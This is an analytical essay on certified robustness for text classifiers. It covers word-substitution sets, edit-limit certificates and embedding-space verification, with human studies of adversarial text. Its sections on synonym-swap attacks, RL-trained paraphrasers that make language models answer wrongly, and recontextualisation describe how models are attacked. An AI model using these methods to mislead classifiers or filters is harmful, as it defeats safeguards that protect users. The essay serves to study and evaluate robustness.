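The same method works on other kinds of text. If x is a lease, p could be "The tenant may keep a dog". If x is a message to a chatbot, p could be "The writer wants to know how to pick a lock". An exact test for the same meaning can therefore answer any yes-or-no question that the text settles. This is more than P2 requires, because a sentiment classifier needs to answer only one such question about each text.

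### How much depends on the definition of meaning

The argument assumes that two texts mean the same if they are true in the same situations. A stricter judge might hold that repeating a point adds emphasis, and that emphasis is part of the meaning. For that judge, adding p would always change the meaning, so the test would reveal nothing about the review.

People do repeat themselves, so the added sentence is not an artificial edit. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, searched several collections of text for sentences already entailed by the preceding five. They counted a sentence only if two classifiers agreed, then removed mistakes by hand. The share was 0.50% in Yelp reviews, 0.24% in Wikipedia and 1.88% in a collection of news articles, and they treat these figures as lower bounds. They also suggest that some of the repetition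 serves to explain, which supports the stricter judge. But a classifier's label often depends only on the claims in the text, and the looser definition is the relevant one for those labels.

The looser definition also implies that adding a theorem to a text that lists the theory's axioms would never change the text's meaning, because the axioms entail every theorem. Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide in general whether one statement follows from others in first-order logic, a standard language for mathematics. Under this definition, therefore, no program could decide M(x) exactly for every text. Most readers would not accept that a list of axioms already contains every theorem, so the argument proves too much. It is more convincing for sentences like "The reviewer liked the film", where any competent reader can see whether the text implies them.

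### Why small edits do not avoid the problem

An exact judge could still label every review even if a designer limited it to small edits instead of arbitrary rewordings. In the film example, the two texts differ by one added sentence of five words, so a judge that was exact for every addition of up to five words could do it.

Word-substitution lists block this construction because they don't allow additions, but a variant works with a single replaced word. We first add "The reviewer saw the film" to the end of the review, which changes nothing because readers of a film review normally assume this already. We then replace "saw" with "liked". The two versions mean the same exactly when the review already implies that the reviewer liked the film. A judge that could decide exactly whether a one-word substitution preserves meaning, for every text and every pair of words, could therefore also label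 reviews.

The designer can avoid the difficulty by allowing only edits, such as doubling a space, whose effect hardly ever depends on the rest of the text. A set built from such edits can be simple and contain almost no mistakes, but it leaves out nearly every real rewording.

### P3: why verifiers need simple sets

Most verification tools accept questions of one form, which *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) writes as

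for every x, if P(x) then Q(f(x)).

For a robustness certificate, P describes the perturbation set and Q is the condition that the label is unchanged. The usual language for writing P and Q allows only linear inequalities, which compare weighted sums of numbers, combined with "and" and "or". An ℓ∞ ball is easy to write in this language, since each pixel needs one inequality for its lowest value and one for its highest. A handwritten digit with 784 pixels needs 1,568 inequalities. Nobody knows how to write "x′ means the same as x" in this language at anything like that length.

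The restriction comes from how the proofs work. In one common method, which Xie and colleagues describe, the tool combines the description of the set, the arithmetic of the network, and the statement that the desired property fails into a single formula. A solver then looks for an input that satisfies the formula. If it can show that none exists, the property holds throughout the set. The more complex the description of the set, the harder the formula is to solve. As *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes, a solver can give an exact answer when the set, the property and the network are all made of linear pieces. In practice, tools often compute approximate bounds instead to save time.

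P3 must require that *membership* in the set is easy to check, so that the check can serve as the test in the reductions above. A short description of the set is not enough. "All texts that mean the same as x" is a short description of M(x), but a verifier cannot use it. Membership in the usual sets is easy to check because a program can evaluate each inequality, look up each word in a substitution list, or count edits with a standard algorithm.

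P3 describes the limits of current tools and, unlike P2, is not a theorem. Some researchers have found ways around it. Xie and colleagues put a second neural network inside the specification, so the rule becomes "if this network detects a stop sign, the car must brake". *Generate and Verify* (2020) uses a network that turns the configuration of a scene into an image, and verifies a range of configurations instead of a range of pixels. The equivalent for text would be a model that judges or generates rewordings. Developers already use model judges for testing, without proofs. *perturber* (2026), a service that produces altered versions of test questions, uses a model to judge meaning, and its measurements "characterize fidelity rather than guarantee it". A proof that relied on such a judge would be only as reliable as the judge.

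### Which tasks the dilemma applies to

Lemma 4 and the appended-sentence argument are both reductions. A reduction shows that anyone who could solve one problem could solve another with little extra work. It compares the difficulty of the two problems but does not show that either is hard.

The dilemma does not apply to a filter that flags messages containing a certain phone number. Two messages have the same label exactly when both contain the number or neither does, which a program can check in one line. The exact same-label set is simple because the task is simple. An exact same-*meaning* set would still be very complex for these messages, but the filter doesn't need one.

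The argument therefore also needs an assumption missing from P1 to P3, that no program much simpler than the model can do the task. The model's size does not establish this, since people sometimes use a large model for work that a small one could do. For most language tasks, the evidence is that people turned to learned models because they could not write rules that worked as well, but nobody has proved that such rules are impossible.

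The reductions also concern exact tests. Real models make mistakes, so a judge that was exact on every pair of texts would have to be better than the model being certified. A designer may accept a nearly correct set, and the reductions provide little information about how closely a simple set can approximate the correct one.

The premises do give a minimum error for one kind of edit, which adds "The reviewer liked the film" to reviews that already make clear whether the reviewer liked it. Each review and its edited version form a pair. The test's verdict on a pair gives a label for the review, and the verdict is wrong exactly when the label is wrong. If every simple classifier mislabels at least 10% of these reviews, then every simple test must misjudge at least 10% of these pairs. But the pairs are a tiny part of all possible rewordings. Across the rest, the missed share and the wrongly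 admitted share could be negligible or close to 100%, and only measurements on real sets can show which.

The argument also does not determine which error a set will have. A designer can reduce the wrongly admitted share to almost zero by allowing only doubled spaces, or reduce the missed share to zero by admitting every possible text. If the premises hold, no simple set can reduce both to zero for every text.

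P2 and P3 imply only that a simple set is inexact. The further conclusion that the guarantee is not worth having depends entirely on P1. In its strict form, P1 implies that a certificate is not worth having if it misses a single rewording, and neither Gilmer and colleagues nor Goodfellow and Papernot go that far. On the graded version, a certificate's value depends on how large the errors are and what its user needs. For example, a company that only wants its filter to withstand misspellings can ask for exactly that, and loses nothing if the set leaves out paraphrases.

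## Word lists and edit limits that leave out real rewordings

The way researchers define a word-substitution list or an edit limit largely determines how many real rewordings it leaves out. Tests on reworded questions show whether models make mistakes on the rewordings left out.

### Sixty million variants in one word order

Jia and colleagues designed their lists so that a verifier could treat each word separately. They started from an automated attack that Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018. That attack replaced one word at a time with a neighbour of the current word, so a word could change repeatedly and drift from its original meaning. Jia and colleagues instead fixed each word's substitutes in advance, using the original text, and allowed only one replacement per position.

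Their language-model filter also checks one word at a time, with all other words unchanged, so it never tests combinations of swaps. For each candidate, it compares the probability of the surrounding passage, up to six words on either side, before and after the swap. The candidate stays on the list if the passage's log probability drops by no more than 5, which allows it to become up to about 150 times less probable.

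Since the choices are independent, multiplication gives the size of the set. Take this sentence:

"The young director quickly made a funny little film about lonely old brothers last summer."

Suppose a word list permits five single-word substitutes for every word in "The young director quickly made a funny little film about lonely old brothers last summer" except "the", "a", "about", "last" and "summer". Each of the ten replaceable words then has six options, counting the original, so the set contains 6^10 = 60,466,176 texts. All of them have fifteen words and end in "last summer". The set leaves out the version that moves "last summer" to the front, even though this keeps all the words and the meaning. It also leaves out any version that splits the sentence in two, uses the passive or shortens "funny little film" to "short comedy".

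The lists also offer no substitutes for many words. In the 50,000-word vocabulary that Jia and colleagues used, 24,389 words have no neighbours close enough to qualify, so nearly half the vocabulary can never change. Longer lists would fill some of these gaps, but they would also let in words with different meanings. When Jia and colleagues linked words to their neighbours, then to their neighbours' neighbours and so on, 19,122 words ended up in one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

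Within these limits, the 2019 results were a large advance. Jia and colleagues certified 74.2% of film reviews and 72.7% of test examples in a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. With ordinary training, the same method could certify fewer than 1% of the reviews. Their training method, however, lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

Later researchers improved the proofs and moved to larger models but mostly kept this kind of set. Wang and colleagues applied their CluCERT certificates, which count replaced words, to large language models. They took synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet and from words with nearby embeddings. *S-GBT* (2026) is also about certified robustness to word substitution.

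### What an edit limit can reach

Inserting a single word takes a text outside every substitution set, as Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) point out in *CERT-ED*. Their own set is an edit limit of r inserted, deleted or replaced words. The certificate comes from a voting procedure:

1. Delete each word of the text at random with a fixed probability p, usually between 80% and 95%, and classify whatever is left.
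2. Repeat this thousands of times and return the most common label.
3. Compute how many edits it would take to overturn the vote.

The third step works as follows. Suppose an attacker replaces r words. In a fraction p^r of the copies, the random deletions remove all r of them, and the attack has no effect. The attacker can therefore influence at most a fraction 1 − p^r of the votes. At worst, each of those votes moves from the winning label to the runner-up, which costs the winner two votes' worth of lead. The label is safe as long as

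lead ≥ 2(1 − p^r).

Insertions and deletions lead to the same limit. The certificate is statistical and holds with 95% confidence, because the lead is estimated from 4,000 random copies.

This formula limits r. The lead cannot exceed 100%, so p^r must be at least one half. A deletion rate of 90% therefore allows at most six edits, and a rate of 95% allows at most thirteen, no matter how long the text is or how one-sided the vote is.

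A full paraphrase usually needs far more edits than that. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) excluded near-copies by keeping only rewordings that shared less than 80% of their words with the original. Every word of the longer text without a counterpart in the other requires at least one edit, so each of these rewordings is more than a fifth of the text's length away from the original. The table compares that minimum with the radii that Huang and colleagues reached.

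| Texts | Average length in words | Median certified radius | Fewest edits for a rewording that shares under 80% of its words |
|---|---|---|---|
| News items, by topic (AG-News) | 38 | 2 | 8 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 2 | 47 |
| Emails (Spam-assassin) | 228 | 6 | 46 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 6 | 54 |
| Satirical and real news (SatNews) | 385 | 8 | 77 |

Even moving "last summer" to the front of the example sentence takes four edits (two deletions and two insertions), more than the median radius for film reviews.

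A higher deletion rate would not close the gap. Covering 47 edits would require a rate of at least 98.5%, which leaves about three words of a 231-word review. The classifier would then have to give the same label to nearly every three-word fragment. The other collections would also be left with three or four words per text, because the number of edits grows in proportion to text length.

These radii do not leave out every real rewording. Replacing "movie" with "film", for example, lies within a radius of one. The exact share left out depends on how one counts rewordings, but hardly any that recast whole sentences can lie within these radii. Huang and colleagues list paraphrasing whole sentences as a separate kind of attack from the word and character edits that their method certifies.

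These sets can contain a huge number of texts even though they allow only a few edits. With a median radius of 8, the set for a SatNews article contains more than 10^54 texts. In the CERT-ED figures, each additional edit multiplies the size by roughly one million to ten million, because the new word can be any of about 50,000 and can go almost anywhere. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) varied the deletion rate with the length of the text and enlarged the median set by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Going by the CERT-ED figures, an increase of 30 orders of magnitude corresponds to four or five more edits.

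### How often rewordings change an answer

Leaving out a rewording does little harm if models handle it correctly anyway. Several studies of question-answering language models have measured how often they do, and found that rewordings of the omitted kind cause real errors. None of these models had a certificate, so the results do not measure how often a certified classifier fails outside its set.

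Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to write several rewordings of each question drawn from two factual collections and two mathematics collections. They kept a rewording only if GPT-4.1-mini also judged that it asked for exactly the same information and a second model classified the two versions as implying each other. People who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed that the questions were the same in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the collection. Thirteen models, up to GPT-4.1, then answered every version with random sampling switched off, so that only the wording could change the answer.

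Average accuracy usually moved by five points or less, but results on individual questions were much less stable. In the worst case, 23% of questions got a different result under the original wording than under most of the rewordings, and up to 47% of the groups of equivalent questions got conflicting answers. The average changes less because gains and losses cancel out. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy by majority vote rose by 1.5 points, although its answer changed on 12.7% of the problems. Not all these changes involve a correct answer, since a model may also replace one wrong answer with another or decline to answer.

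For *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each reword a set of multiple-choice questions, which gave three versions of each question, counting the original. The models saw each version with the options in eight different orders. Choi kept only the questions where a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, was right in all eight orders for one or two versions but not all three. About a third of the 31,610 candidates met this condition.

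On the general-knowledge questions, Llama's accuracy varied between versions with an average standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most consistent of the ten models, averaged about 9 points on these questions and under 3 on mathematics. Llama's figure is high partly because Choi selected questions on which Llama was inconsistent.

The highest failure rates come from Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, who trained a small model to write rewordings that cause mistakes. During training, the small model earned a reward when a question-answering model got the reworded question wrong, but only if a judge, DeepSeek-V3, accepted that the meaning was the same. Yu and colleagues then tested other models on questions that those models had answered correctly in the original wording:

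| Model | Wrong after one rewording | Wrong after at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6–10% | 15–26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38–50% | 50–65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37–46% | 74–86% |

The ranges cover three collections of factual questions and come from the stronger of two rewording models. With the weaker model, GPT-5's lowest figures fell to 4.5% and 12%.

These rates probably overstate the problem. The instructions asked for confusing styles, such as double negatives and archaic language, which few users would choose. The training also rewarded any change of meaning that the judge missed. The judge accepted 87% of the rewordings for one collection, while people who checked a sample of 500 accepted 83%. If the sample is typical, roughly one accepted rewording in twenty changed the question's meaning, a rate not far below GPT-5's error rate for a single rewording.

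Some newer models look steadier, at least on questions of judgement. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each gave the same moral verdict on both wordings in nine or ten out of ten pairs. Ten pairs are too few to rule out a failure rate of 20%. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 285 questions about whether to attend first to a living being or to an object, and kept only the rewordings that two independent judges accepted. Four models showed no reliable shift in their overall choices, but many individual answers can change while the average stays stable, as the mathematics problems above show.

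Stronger models seem to fail less often on rewordings, but failures still appeared in the larger tests of individual questions. An attacker can try many rewordings and needs only one that works, so the worst-of-five figures are closer to the attacker's chances than the single-rewording figures.

### An attack that changes no words

Each of these failures involves a new wording, which a larger set could in principle include. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes recontextualisation, a kind of deception that no larger set would catch. It presents genuine material in a misleading setting, for example an authentic photograph from another event or a real statistic attached to the wrong population.

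Suppose a minister says "The water is safe to drink" in March. In June, after a chemical spill, someone posts the exact quotation as if the minister had said it about the spill. A fact-checking program that reads only the quotation receives the same input in both months, so it returns the same verdict, which is right in March and wrong in June.

In the terms used for images, this attack is an invariance example with an edit of size zero. Since x′ = x, the condition f(x′) = f(x) holds automatically, and no radius is small enough to exclude the attack. Even a set that matched M(x) exactly would not help, because M(x) is defined by comparing texts with each other, and this attack changes only what surrounds the text.

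Kekatos and colleagues also mention a quotation stripped of its qualifying sentence, which is a borderline case. If a program receives the whole speech, the missing sentence is a deletion, which an edit limit could cover if the sentence were short enough. But the input doesn't change if the program receives only the quoted part.

One remedy is to give the program the context as well. The attacker then edits the context, usually by replacing all of it, and someone has to specify which replacements should not change the verdict. Kekatos and colleagues suggest defining a set over claim, evidence and context together, with separate rules for moving a statement in time, cutting a quotation short and swapping the population. They list whether a verifier could handle such a set as an open problem.

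### What a narrow certificate proves

A certificate rules out every attack within the set of edits it covers, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Huang and colleagues describe a spam email into which a published attack had inserted two words. The certificate for that email covered three edits, so neither that attack nor any other using up to three edits could have changed the label.

Training for these certificates also seems to give some protection against attacks that search more widely. One attack in the CERT-ED tests replaces words with synonyms, one after another. An undefended classifier stayed correct on 8% of the attacked film reviews, and the certified one on 54%. All five attacks tested changed words or characters, so this result may not extend to paraphrases of whole sentences.

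At least half of the Spam-assassin emails have a certificate that inserting, deleting or replacing up to six words in total can't change the classifier's answer. Each certificate holds with 95% confidence. To change the answer on one of these emails, a spammer would have to make more than six edits, for example by rewriting the message.

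## Sets that admit edits which change the meaning

A small enough norm ball around an image contains no edits that change its meaning, because people cannot see a change of one brightness step. Text has no changes that small. In their survey of robustness research, Wang and colleagues note that readers almost always notice an edit to a text. Researchers therefore require that the edit keep the meaning, which is much harder to express as a radius than a limit on visibility is.

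Let ε*(x) again be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true label, now counted in edited words. For "The movie was good" it is 1, since replacing "good" with "bad" is enough. A safe radius must be smaller than ε*(x), so the only whole-number radius that is safe for every text is 0, and a set with that radius contains only the original. Counting characters doesn't help, because changing one letter turns "The shop is now open" into "The shop is not open".

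Changing the meaning of a longer text usually takes more edits, but fewer than its length suggests. Replacing one of the many favourable words in a 200-word rave review will rarely make the review negative, but inserting the two words "Just kidding" at the end can. A designer could choose a separate radius for each text, but would then have to find ε*(x) for each one, which requires labelling its edited versions correctly, as the oracle is meant to do.

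Huang and colleagues, whose certificates use an edit limit, acknowledge that a few edits can change the meaning in some tasks. They say sentiment can depend on a single adjective, while fake-news detection typically relies on features of the whole text. Their accuracy figures fit this distinction. Their method deletes most of a text's words, often including any "not", before classifying it. When it deleted 90% of the words, accuracy on unattacked texts fell from 93.5% to 88.3% for film reviews, but only from 98.0% to 97.8% for spam.

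### Synonyms out of context

A word-substitution list is meant to exclude edits that change the meaning, such as replacing "good" with "bad". But many words have several senses, and a substitute that suits one sense can be wrong for another. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a synonym swap turns "the whole race of human kind" into "the whole competition of human kind".

"Competition" is a reasonable substitute for "race" in a sentence about runners, but not in one about the human race. If a synonym list that ignores context includes this substitution, it allows an edit that changes the meaning of the second sentence. If it leaves the substitution out, it misses a valid rewording of the first. A program that picked the right sense each time would solve this, but it would have to understand the sentence.

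Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, measured how often attacks replace a word with a synonym of a different sense. WordNet, a dictionary database, groups synonyms by sense. For "recommend", it lists "commend" under the sense of praising something, and "urge" and "advocate" under the sense of pushing for something. The PWWS attack pools the synonyms of all senses, so it may turn "I highly recommend it" into "I highly urge it". Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 PWWS replacements in news items. Only 20% matched the sense of the original word, 75% belonged to a different sense, and most of the rest were other forms of the same word.

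These figures are approximate because a program identified the senses, and such programs make mistakes. WordNet also separates some senses so finely that a mismatch barely changes the meaning.

Lists built from embeddings can include many words that are not synonyms. Chiang and Lee took the 30 nearest neighbours of each attacked word in an embedding space of the kind that Jia and colleagues used. On average, about one neighbour in the 30 was a WordNet synonym in any sense, and 27 were neither synonyms, antonyms nor other forms of the word. Jia and colleagues use shorter lists, which should be considerably more accurate. Their language-model filter cannot catch every remaining error, because a substitution can change a sentence's meaning and leave it about as probable, as when "The movie was good" becomes "The movie was bad".

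### How small errors add up

Even a very good list can produce many texts whose meaning has changed when several words are swapped at once. Suppose each swap independently has a 98% chance of preserving the meaning, and a text keeps its meaning only if every swap preserves it. A text with n swaps then keeps its meaning with probability 0.98^n, which is 67% for twenty swaps and 13% for a hundred.

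Real swaps are not independent. If a review uses "film" ten times and "picture" is a good substitute once, it is probably good all ten times. Errors are then concentrated in fewer texts, so more texts keep their meaning. Without the independence assumption, the share that keep their meaning could be anywhere from 60% to 98% after twenty swaps, and anywhere from 0% to 98% after a hundred. Swaps that are harmless separately can also be confusing together, which would lower all these figures.

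Counting the texts in a set shows the same effect. The example sentence about the young director had ten replaceable words with five substitutes each, which gave 60,466,176 texts. Suppose that one of the five substitutes for each word changes the meaning. Each position then has five safe choices, counting the original word, so 5^10 = 9,765,625 texts avoid every wrong substitute. The other 84% contain at least one and are wrongly admitted, even though four-fifths of the listed substitutes are correct.

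Edits that change the meaning matter more for certificates than for attacks. An attacker usually stops after changing a few words, but a certificate over a substitution set covers every combination of substitutions, including texts in which all the words have changed.

### What people make of the altered texts

Researchers who design attacks often report that their edits are harmless. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. It replaces words with their neighbours in an embedding space until a classifier's output changes. They wrote that it preserves a text's content, its grammar and the label people give it. Later studies tested such claims with larger groups of readers and found much less support for them.

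*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) examines four attacks on the language model BERT. For each attack, Hauser and colleagues collected 100 word swaps and showed each one to five paid workers, with the changed word highlighted in an eleven-word passage. The workers rated on a seven-point scale whether the change preserved the meaning. Hauser and colleagues accepted a swap if its average rating was at least 5 ("Somewhat Agree").

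In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked a different question about the same four attacks and five others. They recruited 378 people to read altered and unaltered reviews of up to 50 words and label each one positive or negative. The table combines the two studies.

| Attack | Source of the substitutes | Swaps that people accepted as preserving the meaning | Altered reviews that people gave the original label |
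|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Neighbours in an embedding space | 24% | 86% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 13% | 75% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's predictions for the word | 7% | 71% |
| BAE | BERT's predictions, with a strict limit on sentence similarity | 3% | 55% |
| No attack | | | 89% |

The attacks rank in the same order across the studies, even though the texts differed. The results also depend heavily on whether the standard is preserving meaning or preserving labels. TextFooler's swaps usually failed the test of meaning, yet the reviews it altered kept their labels almost as often as unaltered ones. Reviews altered by BAE kept theirs only slightly more often than chance.

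Hauser and colleagues used the calculation from the previous subsection to estimate how many complete attacks preserve the meaning. They raised each attack's acceptance rate to the power of the number of words changed, then averaged over the attacks. The result was about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, which is the basis for their headline claim that 96% to 99% of these attacks do not preserve meaning. No reader judged whole attacks, so these estimates depend on the independence assumption. Hauser and colleagues argue that the estimates are, if anything, too high, partly because readers become less forgiving as changes accumulate.

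Dyrmishi and colleagues found some support for this argument. Reviews with more altered words were less clear and kept less of their original meaning, but the number of altered words had no detectable effect on whether people gave the original label. Compounding therefore seems a serious problem for a guarantee about meaning, and perhaps a smaller one for a guarantee about sentiment.

Neither study directly measures the share of edits that are wrongly admitted, because the attacks kept only edits that changed a classifier's answer. This selection favours edits that change the meaning, since a good classifier should change its answer when the meaning changes. The sets that researchers certify can also be stricter than the ones these attacks search. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested an attack from Jia and colleagues, and people gave the original label to 84% of the reviews it altered, not significantly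 below the 89% for unaltered reviews. Readers rated how well it preserved the meaning at 2.7 out of 4, between "Somehow" and "Almost", the best score of the nine attacks. But this attack may change at most a fifth of the words, while the certificates of Jia and colleagues cover changes to every word that has a substitute.

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark built from fourteen kinds of attack and tested by human readers. Its abstract reports the frequently quoted figure that around 90% of the examples from most attacks either changed the meaning or misled people. The appendix makes the problem look less severe. For the word-level attacks, automatic filters removed 77% to 85% of the examples before anyone read them, because those examples failed to fool all three test models or changed more than 15% of the words.

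Five workers judged each of the remaining examples. Fewer than half of these examples kept their original label with at least four workers agreeing. Depending on the task, 18% to 31% received a different label, and fewer than four workers agreed on another 32% to 52%. Part of this is human error, since a majority vote of the same workers missed the official label on 5% to 15% of unaltered texts.

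### Stricter limits and model-written edits

Tightening an attack's limits removes many bad swaps. Hauser and colleagues raised TextFooler's minimum similarity between words from 0.5 to 0.8, on a scale where perfect synonyms score 1, and also tightened its check on whole sentences. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85% to 8% on news items and from 90% to 11% on Yelp reviews. An earlier study had proposed still stricter cutoffs of 0.90 for words and 0.98 for sentences. Hauser and colleagues object that these would also exclude swaps their workers had accepted at lower scores. Raising the cutoff therefore lets through fewer bad swaps but rejects more acceptable ones.

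Edits proposed by a language model can change a text's meaning. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that deletes words or replaces them with a model's guesses. Human judges found that 7% of the edited texts kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The paper attributes the changes of meaning to the model, which picks words that fit the sentence, sometimes antonyms of the original words. All the judged texts came from a fact-checking collection, and 96% were attacks on a classifier trained to resist attacks, so easier targets might have produced milder edits.

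Rewordings made for testing preserve meaning much more often, as the human check of the questions from Faghih and colleagues showed. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) reworded instructions for a simulated household robot, and three annotators accepted 319 of 328 as keeping the task the same. The other nine all involved swapped words. One rewording replaces "book" with "novel", which works only because "novel" still picks out the right object in the simulated house, whereas in a library it would change the instruction.

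Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, report an even higher rate of 99.8%, for edits ranging from typos to rewordings by GPT-4o. But their criterion was weaker and allowed many changes of meaning, since an edit passed if it left the correct answer unchanged and removed no information needed to find it. A model did most of the judging.

Human judgements of meaning are also less stable than these percentages suggest. Hauser and colleagues had to revise their instructions after a trial in which many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning. They suspected the workers were judging whether both words fitted the sentence. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), three annotators checked several types of paraphrase, and their judgements varied particularly for synonym swaps. So even a careful panel would leave the boundary of M(x) somewhat unclear.

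### Training that makes a model ignore antonyms

The choice of set also affects the model, because developers train models to give the same answer for every text in the set they hope to certify. Chen and colleagues tested whether training a model to keep its answer the same after synonym swaps also makes it do so after changes that should alter its answer.

Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained BERT and its later variant RoBERTa with SAFER, a method for certifying robustness to synonym swaps. At each training step, SAFER randomly replaces words with substitutes from a synonym list, so that the model learns to give the same answer for all of them. Here the list contained each word's near neighbours in an embedding space.

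Chen and colleagues then attacked the models with synonyms and antonyms. The synonym attack could replace any number of words and succeeded if the model changed its answer. The antonym attack replaced one word with an antonym from WordNet and succeeded if the model kept its answer. For example, one antonym attack replaced "employers" with "employee" in a sentence about employers who were still driving. The model predicted that the sentence followed from the text both before and after the change, with equal confidence.

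Because an antonym may leave a "neither" label unchanged, they excluded those cases from the antonym attack. The table gives the results, including those for a remedy that they call Balanced Adversarial Training:

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT | SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
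| BERT | Balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa | SAFER | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa | Balanced | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER made both models much more robust to synonym swaps but somewhat less sensitive to antonyms. Accuracy on ordinary examples hardly changed, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem. The antonym attack also became more successful on three other sentence-pair datasets. On pairs of possibly duplicate questions, for instance, its success rate against BERT rose from 44.9% to 50.1%. Training with smaller batches strengthened both effects.

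The trade-off does not always appear. When Chen and colleagues added or removed a "not" instead of using an antonym, they found a significant trade-off for duplicate questions but not in the main task. A milder kind of training, which teaches the model to resist particular successful attacks, reduced the synonym attack's success rate on BERT to 21.7% and left the antonym attack's at 56.5%, slightly below its level after ordinary training.

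The remedy uses contrastive learning, which trains a model to place similar inputs close together in its internal representation and dissimilar ones far apart. For each text x, the method makes a version s with synonym swaps and a version a with an antonym. It then adds this penalty to the usual training objective:

max(0, d(x, s) + m − d(x, a)),

where d is the distance between two representations and m is a chosen margin. The penalty disappears once the antonym version is farther from x than the synonym version by at least m. In the terms used for an aligned distance, the method teaches the model to rank these two kinds of edit correctly.

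Balanced training reduced the antonym attack's success rate by about 40% compared with ordinary training, but lost most of SAFER's protection against synonyms. For RoBERTa, the synonym attack succeeded 27.5% of the time after balanced training and 10.0% after SAFER. The method also needs a list of antonyms, which covers only one way of changing a text's meaning.

This is weaker evidence than the digit study, in which people saw a new digit inside the ball that a certificate covered. The antonyms came from a separate list, so the altered texts generally lay outside the synonym sets. The experiment shows that insensitivity learned on one set can spread to edits outside it, but it doesn't show a certified set that contains a text with a different true label. People didn't check the antonym examples, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some swaps leave the true label unchanged. For example,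 "The weather is great, we should go out and have fun" still supports suggesting outdoor activities after "bad" replaces "great", so a model that keeps its answer is right. Some of the attack's successes may therefore be cases where the model answered correctly.

### When a certificate proves an error

When a certified set is defined by an edit limit, it takes no experiment to find a text in it whose correct label has changed. At least half of the film reviews tested by Huang and colleagues have a certificate that covers two word edits of any kind. If one of these reviews is favourable, its certificate also covers the same review with "Just kidding" added at the end. The certificate guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the classifier gives both texts the same label. If readers believe the ending, the edited review is unfavourable and one of those labels is wrong.

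As in the digit study, a certificate for a correctly labelled text also proves that the classifier is wrong about any covered text with a different true label. Certified accuracy still counts that certificate as a success. Suppose a test has 100 reviews, and the perturbation sets of 40 contain an edit that reverses the sentiment. A perfect classifier would change its answer on those edits, so it could be certified on at most 60 reviews. A classifier that ignored the decisive words could be certified on all 100, and would then rank above the perfect one on certified accuracy.

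The harm this does depends on the original text. If someone edits a spam email until it is no longer spam, a filter that still blocks it makes a mistake that few people will notice. Starting from a harmless message is more dangerous. Replacing one word turns the good advice "Never send your password by email" into "Please send your password by email". If a filter correctly passes the first message and has a certificate covering that one-word replacement, the certificate guarantees that it will pass the second message too.

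## Regions around an embedding: both errors measured in one study

Unlike a word list or a small edit limit, an embedding region can in principle include a rewording that shares no words with the original, but it can also include unintended sentences. Casadio and colleagues measured how many rewordings such regions leave out and how often they include a sentence of the wrong class.

The study used two collections. One has 6,800 questions to a chatbot, half of which ask, or may be asking, whether the user is talking to a machine, and the classifier has to pick out that half. The other has 1,417 medical and 1,500 non-medical queries, collected from Reddit, and the classifier has to pick out the medical ones. After ordinary training, it was right on about 94% of unaltered test questions in each collection.

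### From a sentence to a box

Verification in embedding space works like this:

1. An embedding model turns the sentence into a list of numbers. Casadio and colleagues mostly used Sentence-BERT, a language model trained to give similar sentences similar embeddings, and represented each sentence by 30 numbers.
2. The researcher draws a box around that point by setting a lowest and a highest value for each number. With a margin of 0.05, a number that equals 0.31 may lie anywhere between 0.26 and 0.36.
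3. A small classifier takes the 30 numbers and returns a label. A verifier tries to prove that the label is the same at every point in the box.
4. To find out whether the proof covers a new sentence, anyone can embed the sentence and check that all 30 numbers lie within their ranges.

The box can have different margins in different directions. Casadio and colleagues also took a sentence such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", made six word-level edits of it, embedded all seven versions and drew the smallest box that contained them. They rotated the axes first to get a tighter fit. If the points lie along a diagonal line, for example, a box turned to follow the line contains much less empty space than an upright one.

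The box is as simple as P3 requires, because the verifier only has to handle 30 ranges. The set of texts inside it is complicated, however, because an embedding model with 22 million parameters determines which sentences land there. The proof does not cover that model, which in effect judges meaning.

### The embedding gap

Most points in such a box correspond to no sentence, because sentences are discrete and the embedding space is continuous. People can embed a given sentence and check whether it falls in the box, but they have no way to list the sentences the box contains. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap, and they also use the term when an embedding model places sentences with different meanings close together.

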